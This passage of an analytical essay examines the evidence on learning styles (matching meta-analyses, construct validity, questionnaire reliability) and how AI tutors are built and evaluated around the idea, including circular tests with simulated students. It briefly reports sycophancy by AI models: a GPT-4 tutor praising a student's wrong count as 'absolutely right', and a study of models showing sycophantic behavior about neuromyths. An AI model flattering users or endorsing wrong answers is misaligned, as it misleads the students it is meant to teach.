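Chance alone could produce a similar share. Suppose matching does nothing, each measure compares two groups, and their measured effects vary independently and symmetrically around zero. Each effect then has a 50% chance of being positive, so both will be positive 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. This is a rough check of the published count, not a result from the meta-analysis, and its assumptions favor a high figure. If one method is better for everyone, for example, matching helps one group and hurts the other, so both groups should benefit less than 25% of the time.

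The same calculation predicts that both groups will do *worse* with matched instruction 25% of the time. The published effect sizes show this on only three measures. Chance variation around zero therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, and some of the double gains may be real. It's hard to be more definite because many of the measures come from the same students. One study, by Hazra and colleagues (2013), supplied four of the 11 crossovers.

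The best single result for matching comes from Kassaian (2007), who had 66 university students learn new vocabulary by either hearing or seeing the words. As the matching hypothesis predicts, both groups did better with the matched method, by 0.64 to 0.80, on tests in two different weeks. The estimates are relatively precise.

Other large crossovers are less convincing. Chui and colleagues (2021) studied only 18 trainee pilots. Tadayonifar and colleagues (2021) found effects above 2 for both groups, but had only 13 students. Rassaei (2018) ran a very similar experiment with 62 students, also giving English learners definitions in text or audio, and found that audio was better for both groups.

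Kam and colleagues (2020) found that captions on a video lecture helped visual learners and hindered auditory ones, with effects of almost 0.8. They classified students by testing how much they relied on captions. The students were learning English, so those who relied on captions may have had trouble following spoken English. Captions would then have helped by making up for weak listening skills, which can improve with practice, rather than by matching a lasting style.

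Expectations may also contribute. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment by Moser and Zumbach (2015), who gave students a learning-styles test and then told them a false result. Students scored higher with materials that matched the false label, but matching to their real results made no difference. In most of the pooled studies, students answered questions about their preferences shortly before the lesson. Only three clearly asked them afterward, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a style from the effect of having just thought about one.

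Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefits of matching, given its cost, "too small and too infrequent to warrant widespread adoption." For comparison, they cite effects for two changes that are the same for every student. Accompanying pictures with speech instead of written text had an effect of 0.70, and dividing a lesson into parts that learners take at their own pace had an effect of 0.32.

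### A second review and a smaller estimate

A year later, Hattie and O'Leary (2025) reached a much lower figure in *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?*, which drew on 17 existing meta-analyses covering about 105,000 people. They separated studies that tested matching from studies that correlated learning styles with achievement. The matching studies had an average effect of d = 0.04, where d is another measure of the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The correlational studies had an average correlation of r = 0.24.

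The correlation does not show that matching works, because these studies need not involve any matched instruction. For example, one statement on Kolb's questionnaire is about liking to analyze things and break them down into parts. If students who agree with it get better grades, that might be because analyzing things helps anyone who does it. Hattie and O'Leary argue that correlational research often confuses styles with learning strategies in this way. A correlation of 0.24 also accounts for less than 6% of the differences in performance, as Whitfield (2025) points out in *From Categories to Clarity*.

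Even so, a reader could mistake the correlation for evidence that matching works. An r of 0.24 converts to a d of about 0.5 under a standard formula that assumes two groups of equal size, which is more than ten times the figure for matching. Hattie told EducationHQ that researchers have moved away from testing matching and toward such correlations. That shift would help explain how learning styles could keep gaining apparent support without new evidence that matching helps.

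The separation does not explain why Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found 0.31 while Hattie and O'Leary found 0.04, because both figures come from tests of matching. But the gap is smaller than it looks, since the confidence interval around 0.31 extends down to 0.05, just above the lower estimate.

The two reviews also summarize different research. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger selected individual studies in which a crossover could appear, while Hattie and O'Leary combined the averages of earlier meta-analyses, each with its own rules. Fourteen of the 21 studies in the 2024 paper date from 2018 or later, so older meta-analyses could not have included them. Several of these newer studies, including the three on learning English, raised the average.

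An earlier meta-analysis supports this explanation. In *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, Aslaksen and Lorås (2018) also looked only at matching by mode of presentation and found no overall improvement in learning, so that restriction alone can't explain the higher figure in 2024. The choice of studies probably matters more, particularly when a few large effects can move the average.

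Neither average shows whether matching works for a particular style and lesson. An effect of 0.04 could mean that matching never matters, or that it helps about as often as it hurts. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that averages in meta-analyses are often meaningless because they include invalid tests and combine results too different to put on one scale. The experiments pooled here cover subjects from flight simulators to English grammar, and in many of them the effect of matching mostly reflects which method was better.

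### Responses and new evidence since 2025

The education writer Stephen Downes (2025) praised Hattie and O'Leary for showing that the debate confuses teaching strategies with learning strategies. Downes thought this explained the appeal of learning styles better than the usual skepticism does, but he did not challenge the estimate of 0.04.

The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that rates teaching methods for schools, applies a stricter standard than either review. In October 2025 it updated its page on learning styles and rated their impact "unclear" because of insufficient evidence. It normally estimates how many extra months of progress a method produces, but it gave no figure for learning styles because no study met its inclusion criteria.

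This rating means that the Foundation found no studies rigorous enough to support an estimate, not that it found matching to have no effect. The Foundation still advises against sorting students by style, partly because labels may lead students to blame their style when they struggle and to doubt that effort will help.

A newer experiment had a similar result to most of the earlier ones. Pedro De Bruyckere (2026), in *Another new study, another blow to the learning styles myth*, reports that Marietta Papadatou-Pastou and colleagues found no benefit from matching instruction to supposed learning styles. They did find an advantage for audiovisual instruction.

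## Construct validity and the kind of failure learning styles represent

Teaching to a learning style could fail to help for three reasons. People may not have lasting styles. They may have them, but the questionnaires may sort people badly. Or the questionnaires may sort people well, but the style may make no difference to which lesson works best. Calling learning styles an "invalid construct" could mean any of these, but a better questionnaire would fix only the second. Psychologists have worked on distinguishing such failures since the 1950s, when they were trying to decide what personality and intelligence tests measure.

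### A network of predictions

An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can check the test later by seeing whether the high scorers became good workers. A test of anxiety is harder to check, because no single observation settles how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed construct validity as the standard for such cases. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what test publishers should have to show.

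Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against a theory, made up of statements about how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these statements a nomological network, meaning a system of laws. At least some of the statements have to predict observations, because otherwise nothing could count against the construct.

They give an invented example. Scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none.) The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher then finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The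 scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. No single result is decisive, but together the results fit anxiety better than ambition.

A theory of visual learners makes predictions of the same kind. Someone who scores as visual in September should score as visual in November, and should learn visually in chemistry as well as in history. Different questionnaires should give that person the same label. The score shouldn't simply reflect a good visual memory or poor reading. Visual learners should learn more from pictures than from speech, and auditory learners should do the reverse. Only this last prediction needs a matching experiment, so researchers can learn a good deal about the trait without one.

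Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the theory. The failure alone doesn't show which is correct. A researcher may provisionally accept any of the three, but a revised theory needs new data. Suppose matching fails for visual learners in general, and a defender replies that it works for *strongly* visual learners. That is a new hypothesis, and the old experiment can't confirm it.

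Practitioners have less freedom. Cronbach and Meehl write that for them "the burden of proof is on the test," and that they shouldn't use a test to make final decisions about people until evidence supports it. A teacher can therefore decline to sort a class by learning styles without first proving that the styles are unreal.

People also have to agree on what they are testing. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works. This is a serious difficulty for learning styles, with 71 schemes in circulation. According to Coffield and colleagues, the leading theorists tend to ignore one another's work, and successful questionnaires are profitable enough to make criticism unwelcome.

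Other constructs also have gaps in their nomological networks. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Separating a trait from the method of measuring it

Two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the trait they are named after. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Raters who admired a teacher probably gave that teacher high marks for everything, since the two traits are unlikely to be so closely related.

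*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to detect this. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method (discriminant evidence).

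Campbell and Fiske took the following example of failure from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated the children for courtesy and honesty, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same two traits. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
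| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of courtesy correlate only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty only 0.12. Yet classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of either rating. Classmates tended to rate the same children as courteous and honest, perhaps because those children were popular. The word test for courtesy correlated slightly more with ratings of honesty (0.14) than with ratings of courtesy (0.13). The reliabilities of the classmates' ratings, all 0.80 or above, would not have revealed the problem.

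A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. In a 1936 study, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. One of them, on recognizing other people's mental states, correlated 0.47 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske conclude that these data do not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

Their method also separates reliability from validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is agreement between measurements made in very similar ways, such as the same questionnaire given a month apart. Validity requires agreement between measurements made in very different ways. If two questionnaires both ask people how they like to learn, agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity.

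### From kinds of validity to an argument

By the 1990s, many specialists had stopped treating construct validity as one kind of validity among several. The psychologist Samuel Messick set out an influential version of the newer view in 1989 and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). On this view, validity is an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people give to scores and the actions they take because of them. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same score can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. A high visual score on VARK might be good evidence that someone likes diagrams but poor evidence that they learn best from them.

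Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test may leave out an important part of the construct, or its scores may partly reflect something irrelevant. A science test written in difficult prose has the second problem, because poor readers get low scores even if they know the science. A measure of learning style has the same problem if it depends on how well students understand spoken English, which may have happened in Kam and colleagues' experiment on captions.

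The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guide to testing in the United States, takes a similar approach. Three organizations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence: the content of the test, the processes people use to respond, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

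Five sources are a lot to collect, and the list doesn't specify where to begin. In 1992, the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out the argument that leads from a score to a decision, then looking for evidence where the argument is weakest. His example was a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and he examined seven assumptions behind it. Messick thought the approach helpful but pointed out that an argument can omit an assumption. Kane did not examine the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another.

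Placing students by their algebra score has the same logic as matching them by learning style. The test may measure algebra perfectly, but placement makes sense only if the students sent to the remedial course do better than they would have without it. Matching by learning style would require showing that questionnaire answers reveal a preference, that the preference is a lasting trait, that the trait affects how people learn, and that teaching should be chosen to fit it. Evidence that the questionnaire measures a preference does little to support the decision about how to teach.

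### How learning-style questionnaires fare

Experts can judge whether an algebra test's content covers algebra because they roughly agree on what algebra includes, but nobody can make the same judgment about a general test of learning style, since the schemes disagree about what a style is. A questionnaire could still cover one scheme well, but evidence for that scheme would not carry over to the others. Coffield and colleagues conclude that it matters fundamentally which questionnaire people choose.

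How people arrive at their answers is a bigger problem. To know whether "I study best when the lights are dim" is true, a respondent would have to compare how much they learn in dim and bright light. Few people have made that comparison, so they probably report what feels comfortable or what they remember. Willingham and colleagues suggest asking students, as a classroom exercise, whether a self-described visual learner would be more likely to choose spoken directions on a questionnaire just after a good experience with spoken GPS directions. If so, the answer partly reflects that recent experience.

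Internal structure concerns whether the items behave as the theory predicts. One common measure is internal consistency, or how strongly answers to items on the same scale correlate. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. Retest reliability, a separate check, is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. In *Learning Styles Inventories*, Álvarez-Montero, Leyva-Cruz and Moreno-Alcaraz (2018) updated Coffield and colleagues' assessment of these properties with 58 documents from 2005 to 2010. They required an alpha of at least 0.80 and a retest correlation of at least 0.70 on every scale. The table gives the range across scales in five of the samples they reviewed.

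| Questionnaire | People | Internal consistency (alpha) | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolb's Learning Style Inventory | 452 | 0.82 to 0.89 | not given |
| Kolb's Learning Style Inventory | 340 | 0.72 to 0.81 | not given |
| Kolb's Learning Style Inventory | 103 | 0.58 to 0.71 | not given |
| Felder's Index of Learning Styles | 138 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Felder's Index of Learning Styles | 89 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.86 |

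These results are mediocre and uneven, but not hopeless. Six studies reported alphas for Kolb's inventory, and all four scales reached 0.80 in only one of them. (The review's summary table lists a different study as meeting this cutoff, but two of that study's scales fell short.) The cutoff is fairly strict, though, and several scales missed it narrowly. Felder's index did better on retests, where six of eight correlations reached 0.70. For its visual-verbal scale, the one closest to the popular idea of learning styles, the correlation was 0.60 in one sample and 0.70 in the other.

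Some questionnaires about the senses do much worse. The Barsch Learning Style Inventory has published alphas of 0.54 for its visual scale, 0.56 for auditory and 0.38 for kinesthetic. A high alpha wouldn't establish validity either. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can even lower validity, because items should correlate only as strongly as the theory predicts. For example, a scale made of eight rewordings of "I like diagrams" would have an excellent alpha but would be a very narrow test.

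Researchers can also use factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. A questionnaire about visual, auditory and kinesthetic learning should produce three groups. When 242 university students in Norway filled in the Barsch inventory and a second questionnaire of the same kind, their answers to neither one fit that pattern. VARK, which unusually lets people choose several answers to one question, has done better. An analysis that allowed for this format gave preliminary support to VARK's four preferences and found adequate reliability, but raised concerns about the wording and scoring. The evidence on Kolb's inventory is thin because every test of its structure in the studies Álvarez-Montero and colleagues collected used a statistical method that they consider unfit for the purpose.

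Even a sound set of scales may not sort people into types. Across 11 groups of university students who took VARK (1,758 people), 47% came out as "multimodal," meaning they had more than one preferred mode. The share ranged from 13% to 76% across the groups.

The fourth source is the relation between a questionnaire and other measures. Two scales of Felder's index correlated between 0.60 and 0.69 with similar scales on a questionnaire by Pelley, which is respectable but below the 0.70 that the review required. The index's correlations with Kolb's inventory and Riding's test of cognitive style were all below 0.50, and some were negative. Some of this disagreement is expected because the schemes define styles differently. Differing definitions explain less well the results for two questionnaires that resembled Kolb's but used other answer formats. These correlated with Kolb's at only 0.36 to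 0.40, which suggests that the format strongly affects the score.

Most of these comparisons set one self-report against another, so some of the agreement could come from the shared method. Massa and Mayer's experiments came closer to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind because they compared preferences with abilities. The weak relation they found is good discriminant evidence if a style is a preference, but it also suggests that the preference reveals little about what a person is good at.

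Kolb's inventory is also a poor predictor of how well people will do. Álvarez-Montero and colleagues judged that none of 13 studies showed that it adequately predicts outcomes such as grades. In the largest study, of 742 people, styles correlated at 0.22 with critical thinking. This counts against using the inventory to predict achievement, but not directly against matching lessons to styles, because a style could have no effect on average grades and still determine which lesson suits a student.

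Less research has examined the consequences of using the questionnaires. The Education Endowment Foundation is concerned that a label may lead students to doubt the value of effort. The questionnaires may also help students by getting them to think about how they study, which was Fleming and Mills's purpose in creating VARK.

### Could poor questionnaires hide a real effect?

Defenders of learning styles can turn this evidence to their advantage. If the questionnaires are unreliable, experiments that use them might miss a real benefit of matching. The argument is sound in principle, because random error in a measurement makes its relations with everything else look weaker. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a simple formula gives its size:

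observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a learning-style scale has a reliability of 0.60, as Felder's visual-verbal scale did in one sample, and the test of learning has a reliability of 0.85. The square root of 0.60 × 0.85 is 0.71, so a perfect correlation would appear as 0.71, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.21. To have an 80% chance of detecting the weaker correlation, a researcher would need about 170 people instead of about 85. Many matching experiments were much smaller.

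The formula can also show when unreliability is not enough to explain a low correlation. In the schoolchildren's data, the reliabilities for courtesy were 0.82 and 0.28, so the highest correlation the two measures could show was about 0.48. The observed correlation was 0.13. Dividing 0.13 by 0.48 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.27, which is still far too low for two measures of the same trait.

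Matching experiments usually sort people into groups, and measurement error puts some of them in the wrong group. Suppose researchers divide students at the midpoint of a scale with a reliability of 0.60. If the trait and the errors both follow bell curves, about 22% of students would be in the wrong group, and about 30% would change groups if they took the questionnaire again.

Suppose that, compared with speech, pictures raise true visual learners' scores by 10 points and lower true auditory learners' scores by 10. If 20% of each group has the wrong label, pictures raise the average score of the group labeled visual by 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 10 = 6 points and lower that of the group labeled auditory by 6, so the crossover is smaller but still present.

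Wrong labels can do more harm when one group's benefit is much larger than the other's. If pictures cost true auditory learners only 2 points, the group labeled auditory *gains* 0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points from pictures. The crossover disappears, and testing more students would not bring it back. A defender of learning styles could therefore argue that wrong labels hid a crossover in some of the experiments where one method came out best for every group.

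The three experiments on learning English, in which audio beat text for both groups, allow a rough test. Call audio's lead A in the auditory group and T in the text group. Imagine that audio did nothing for true text learners. Its whole lead in the text group would then come from auditory learners with the wrong label, and their share would be T / (A + T). For a real crossover to be hiding in the results, the share of wrong labels would have to be higher still. (The calculation assumes the same share in both groups.)

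| Experiment | Audio's lead, auditory group | Audio's lead, text group | Wrong labels needed to hide a crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rassaei (2018) | 2.16 | 1.38 | more than 39% |
| Mujtaba and colleagues (2022) | 1.46 | 0.58 | more than 28% |
| Rassaei (2019) | 1.69 | 0.18 | more than 10% |

A coin toss would mislabel 50% of students, so the first experiment could hide a crossover only if its questionnaire were close to useless. The second could hide one only if its questionnaire were somewhat worse than Felder's visual-verbal scale. The third would need an error rate of only 10%, which is entirely plausible, so it may well have hidden a small benefit of text for true text learners.

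Other results are harder to explain this way. In Cuevas and Dawson's experiment, visualizing helped the auditory group more than the visual group. Correcting for wrong labels would widen that difference and move the result further from what matching predicts. The scale for sensing and intuitive learners has the best retest figures in Felder's index, at 0.81 and 0.86, but Cook, Thompson and colleagues found no benefit from matching on that distinction. If unreliable labels were the main obstacle, an effect should have been easier to find there than for visual and verbal learners.

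So the defense works for some experiments, and it gives a reason not to declare that learning styles don't exist. Willingham and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that anyway, since a new experiment might always find them. The defense is much less useful for teaching, because it concedes that the questionnaire doesn't reliably identify a student's style. In Rassaei's 2019 experiment, students whom the questionnaire labeled as text learners did slightly better with audio, whatever their true style. A tutor has only the label to go on, and following it would have made those students worse off.

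### What failed

Cronbach and Meehl's network makes it hard to decide whether the trait itself exists, because if a construct is whatever fits a set of correlations, several different things may fit. A liking for pictures, a good visual memory and trouble with reading could each lead a student to choose diagrams and to do well with them. Picking out one of the three would take a very detailed theory, which psychology rarely has.

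*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Correlations with other tests can be useful clues, but they don't make a test valid. Borsboom and colleagues think researchers should instead study how the attribute produces the score.

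Borsboom's standard makes validity a yes-or-no matter, whereas Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know how much of the variation in scores a construct explains. They imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task requiring creativity and 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition is not creativity. Squaring the correlations suggests that creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Under Borsboom's standard, we would first have to establish whether creativity exists for the test to measure.

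Whether the VARK questionnaire is a valid measure of learning styles depends on what "learning style" means. If a style is a lasting preference for pictures or speech, it probably exists. Liking diagrams presumably causes people to choose diagrams on VARK, so VARK may be a valid, if rough, measure of that preference. If a style is a trait that determines which kind of teaching suits a person best, the evidence is much weaker. Nobody has shown that such a trait causes people's answers, and people would give the same answers if they were just comfortable with a familiar method.

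Several learning-styles questionnaires measure preferences tolerably well, but none has a good record of identifying how people learn best. Some of Felder's scales give fairly stable scores, while Kolb's results vary from sample to sample and the Barsch scales are too inconsistent to sort people by learning style.

The claim that matching helps failed most clearly, and measuring preferences better probably wouldn't change that. In the experiments on English learners, the questionnaires picked up a difference related to how students learned, but matching was still the wrong policy.

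"Invalid construct" is a reasonable name for a trait that doesn't exist, or for a questionnaire that measures something else, but a poor name for a false claim about what helps students learn. Height, for example, is a valid construct even though it is no guide to teaching. The two kinds of failure overlap only when people define a learning style as the trait that makes matching work, because evidence against matching is then also evidence against the trait.

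A benchmark that rewards a tutor for matching its teaching to a student's learning style assumes that students have learning styles, that these can be measured, and that matching improves learning. If students have no such styles, the tutor has nothing to adapt to. If the styles can't be measured, the tutor adapts to noise, and a student may get diagrams on Monday and recordings on Thursday. If matching doesn't improve learning, the tutor can adapt to a student's style correctly without helping the student. The first two assumptions belong to the attribute claim and the third to the benefit claim. A designer who asks only whether learning styles are a "valid construct" could easily check the first two and forget the third.

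### Do consequences belong to validity?

Psychologists disagree about whether the consequences of using a test bear on its validity. Messick argues that they do. People give tests so that they can use the scores, so whether a test works depends partly on the consequences of using it. He treats these consequences as one more kind of evidence about what the scores mean, not as a separate "consequential validity."

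He also argues that harm from a test doesn't automatically make it invalid, a limit that critics can miss. If a math test accurately shows that one school's students are behind, and the school loses money as a result, the loss is a problem of social policy. If the students score badly because the questions use unfamiliar vocabulary, the harm comes from a flaw in the test and counts against its validity.

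Other specialists think this definition of validity is too broad. The education researcher James Popham argued in 1997 that test makers should care about consequences but keep them out of the definition of validity, which concerns whether the conclusions people draw from scores are accurate. People can use an accurate test foolishly, and calling the test invalid would confuse those who have to fix the problem. Borsboom and colleagues' definition excludes consequences altogether, since what people do with a thermometer reading has no effect on whether temperature caused it.

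Messick answered this kind of objection by arguing that values were always part of testing. A label such as "intelligence" or "competence" implies a judgment about what is worth having, and leaving values out of the definition only makes them harder to examine. This argument is persuasive about labels, but it doesn't show that accuracy and usefulness are the same property. Critics can agree that someone should examine the values and still want a separate word for accuracy.

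*Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on evaluating AI, defines validity by Borsboom's standard and uses Messick's as the procedure for gathering evidence. It describes consequences as the most controversial kind of evidence.

Whether a public-interest evaluation counts as valid can depend on the definition of validity. The invented tutoring metric involves the student's learning style and the tutor's tendency to adapt to it. That tendency exists, since some models adapt more than others, and it causes the scores if the grading is sound. By Borsboom's standard, the metric could therefore be a valid measure of the tendency, even if adapting is useless. By Messick's, it would be invalid once anyone took a high score as a sign of good teaching, because the evidence doesn't support that interpretation. Popham would accept the measurement, reject the conclusion about teaching, and treat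 any harm to students as a separate question. On all three views, the designer still needs evidence that adapting helps students, but on Borsboom's, the designer could establish validity without looking for that evidence.

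## Learning styles in the design and testing of AI tutors

The invented tutoring metric resembles real AI research. Researchers have prompted models to teach to a learning style, trained a tutor to do so, and instructed LLM judges to score such teaching higher. Most of these projects did not measure whether anyone learned more.

Belief in learning styles was already common among teachers. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers agreed that people learn better when information comes in their preferred style. Someone who consults teachers when designing a tutor will probably hear this idea presented as common sense.

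### Can a model teach to a style?

A tutor can match its teaching to a style only if its lessons differ from style to style. In *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching*, Weijers, Fidelis de Castilho and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4's lessons do. They wrote four prompts, one for each type of learner in a scheme based on Kolb's: those who learn by experiencing, conceptualizing, applying or creating. They ran each prompt 25 times on the same computer science exercise, which asks how often certain items appear together in a list of transactions.

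Weijers and colleagues converted each of the 100 answers into a set of numbers representing its meaning and found no clear clusters. They then removed the labels and asked GPT-4 to sort the answers by style. It put 79 under "applying," 11 under "experiencing," 9 under "conceptualizing" and 1 under "creating." There were 25 answers in each style, so GPT-4 could have sorted at most 46 correctly (25 + 11 + 9 + 1).

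Even the scoring claim is doubtful here, because it is much harder to tell whether an explanation is written for people who "learn by applying" than whether a tutor has drawn a diagram. Weijers and colleagues thought the sample answers they read did reflect the intended styles, though they called their results preliminary. Newer models may also follow such prompts better.

Weijers and colleagues published these results before running their planned study, which would test about 100 students before and after they used the tutor and compare tailored lessons with standard ones. The plan included no group taught in a mismatched style, so even a gain from tailored lessons could not have confirmed the matching hypothesis.

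In one of their sample conversations, the tutor made a more basic mistake by praising a wrong answer. A student counted one transaction that contained three particular items, when there were two, and the tutor replied, "Fantastic job! You're absolutely right!" Weijers and colleagues made such mistakes less common by telling the model to solve the problem itself before responding. That change would help students whatever their learning style, if they have one.

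### A tutor trained on cartoon characters

*One Size doesn't Fit All* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a math tutor called PACE, which was trained around Felder and Silverman's scheme. PACE's students were six characters inspired by the children's television series *Recess*, and GPT-4 played both the students and their teacher. One character, Spinelli, is tough and fiery and likes wrestling and art. From profiles like this, GPT-4 classified each character as a sensory or intuitive, active or reflective, and sequential or global learner. Liu and colleagues left out the visual scale because the tutor communicates in text. GPT-4 then wrote teaching guidelines for those styles and used them to guide the character through a word problem.

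In the published example, a problem about cars in a traffic jam becomes one about wrestlers leaving a ring. This adapts the lesson to an interest and might well hold the attention of a child who loves wrestling, but the tutor could do it without determining whether Spinelli is a sensory learner.

Liu and colleagues used 1,200 of these conversations to train a smaller model and kept 150 for testing. They had first removed short conversations and any that left the student's problem unresolved, so the tutor learned from and was compared with only conversations that appeared successful.

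Liu and colleagues scored PACE in two ways. The first was to measure how closely its replies resembled the ones GPT-4 had written as the teacher. PACE averaged 34.6 across nine measures of similarity, compared with 27.7 for the best of the other models. Without the learning-style step, its average fell to 32.7, which they took as evidence that considering students' styles is important. But GPT-4 had followed style guidelines when it wrote the comparison replies, so a tutor without those guidelines would resemble it less even if the guidelines did not help students.

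The second method was to have GPT-4 rank the tutors' replies on six criteria. Personalization included "the consideration of the student's learning styles," and consistency included whether replies fitted those styles. PACE ranked first on all six. The only people involved were the researchers, who cleaned up the conversations and wrote sample rankings. No student used the tutor, although the researchers credit PACE in the paper's abstract with "significantly improving the overall learning experience and outcomes."

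### Why a simulated test confirms the idea

Designers who test a tutor on simulated students can easily assume what the test is supposed to find out. Suppose they prompt a model to play a visual learner who gets lost in long verbal explanations. The tutor receives the same description and offers a diagram. The model playing the student follows its prompt and replies that everything is now clear. An LLM judge, told that good tutors adapt to learning styles, gives the tutor the top score.

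The matching hypothesis was written into the simulated student's script. A real student might enjoy the diagram and still fail a quiz a week later, but the simulated student takes no later quiz, and its reply depends on how the script describes visual learners.

PACE differs slightly from this example because the scripts gave the characters personalities and GPT-4 inferred their learning styles. But the scripts also included an instruction for the characters to be open to the teacher's encouragement, and Liu and colleagues then removed the conversations that ended without a solution.

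A little probability shows how much such a test is worth. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that matching works, and a simulated test would favor the matched tutor 95% of the time *whether or not* matching works. After a favorable result, the chance that matching works is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 10%

The result has taught us nothing. Now suppose that an experiment with real students would favor matching 80% of the time if it works and 5% of the time if it does not. After a favorable result, the chance would be

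0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

The simulated test provides no evidence about the hypothesis because it would give the same result if the hypothesis were false, no matter how many conversations the designers ran.

This kind of test could support astrology just as well. If each simulated student had a star sign and each tutor had a guide to teaching by star sign, a model playing an impatient Aries would probably praise short, fast lessons. A judge asked whether those lessons suited an Aries would probably say yes.

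Simulated students are still useful for checking whether a tutor gives away answers or praises mistakes, as GPT-4 did in the transactions exercise, because these checks don't require a theory of how people learn.

### Could better simulations help?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes dependence on believable simulated students as the most overlooked problem in both training and evaluating AI tutors. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how believable such students are, using about 1,900 real online conversations in which tutors helped middle-school students with math. A model was given a conversation up to the student's turn and wrote what the student might say next, and the researchers compared this with what the student actually wrote.

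Some of the models only had instructions to act like a student. Others had additional training on real students' messages. The table gives the range of results for four ways of prompting and four trained models.

| How often the simulated student… | Prompted | Trained on real students |
|---|---|---|
| made the same kind of move, such as answering or asking a question | 50–58% | 66–68% |
| was right or wrong when the real student was | 59–60% | 56–58% |
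| made the same mistake, when the real student made one | 1–3% | 5–8% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone testing a tutor, because much of tutoring is responding to mistakes. Training helped, but even the trained models rarely reproduced the real student's error. One prompt included a personality profile that another model had estimated from the very conversation being predicted. Even with that profile, the prompted model reproduced only 3% of the mistakes.

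In *StudentSim*, Zhai and Gao (2026) suggest a way to make simulated students more realistic. They train a simulator on data from many students, then adapt it to each individual so that it imitates both the student's answers and how those answers change with a tutor's guidance. Their simulators outperformed GPT-5.4 in all three subjects tested. Human experts also rated a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators as more accurate and more personalized than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

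This approach could avoid the circularity. If the data came from students who had tried both diagrams and text, a simulator could learn that a self-described visual learner remembered more from the text. But collecting those data would mean doing much of the work of a matching experiment first. The chess result also rests on experts' opinions of the tutor, not on how much its students improved.

### Trials with real students

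Two trials tested style-based personalization with people. *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024) describes one with 23 seventh and eighth graders at a Connecticut middle school. Each student read four pairs of paragraphs and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The paragraphs in a pair covered the same material but differed on one of Felder and Silverman's four scales. The researchers replaced "visual or verbal" with "imagery or no imagery" because everything was text. GPT-4 used the four choices to write a profile of the student's preferences.

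GPT-4 then rewrote two new science texts, following the profile for 12 randomly chosen students and the opposite of the profile for the other 11. Each student chose between the rewritten text and a generic version, without knowing which was which. Students with matched texts chose the rewritten version 15 times out of 24, while those with mismatched texts chose it 8 times out of 22.

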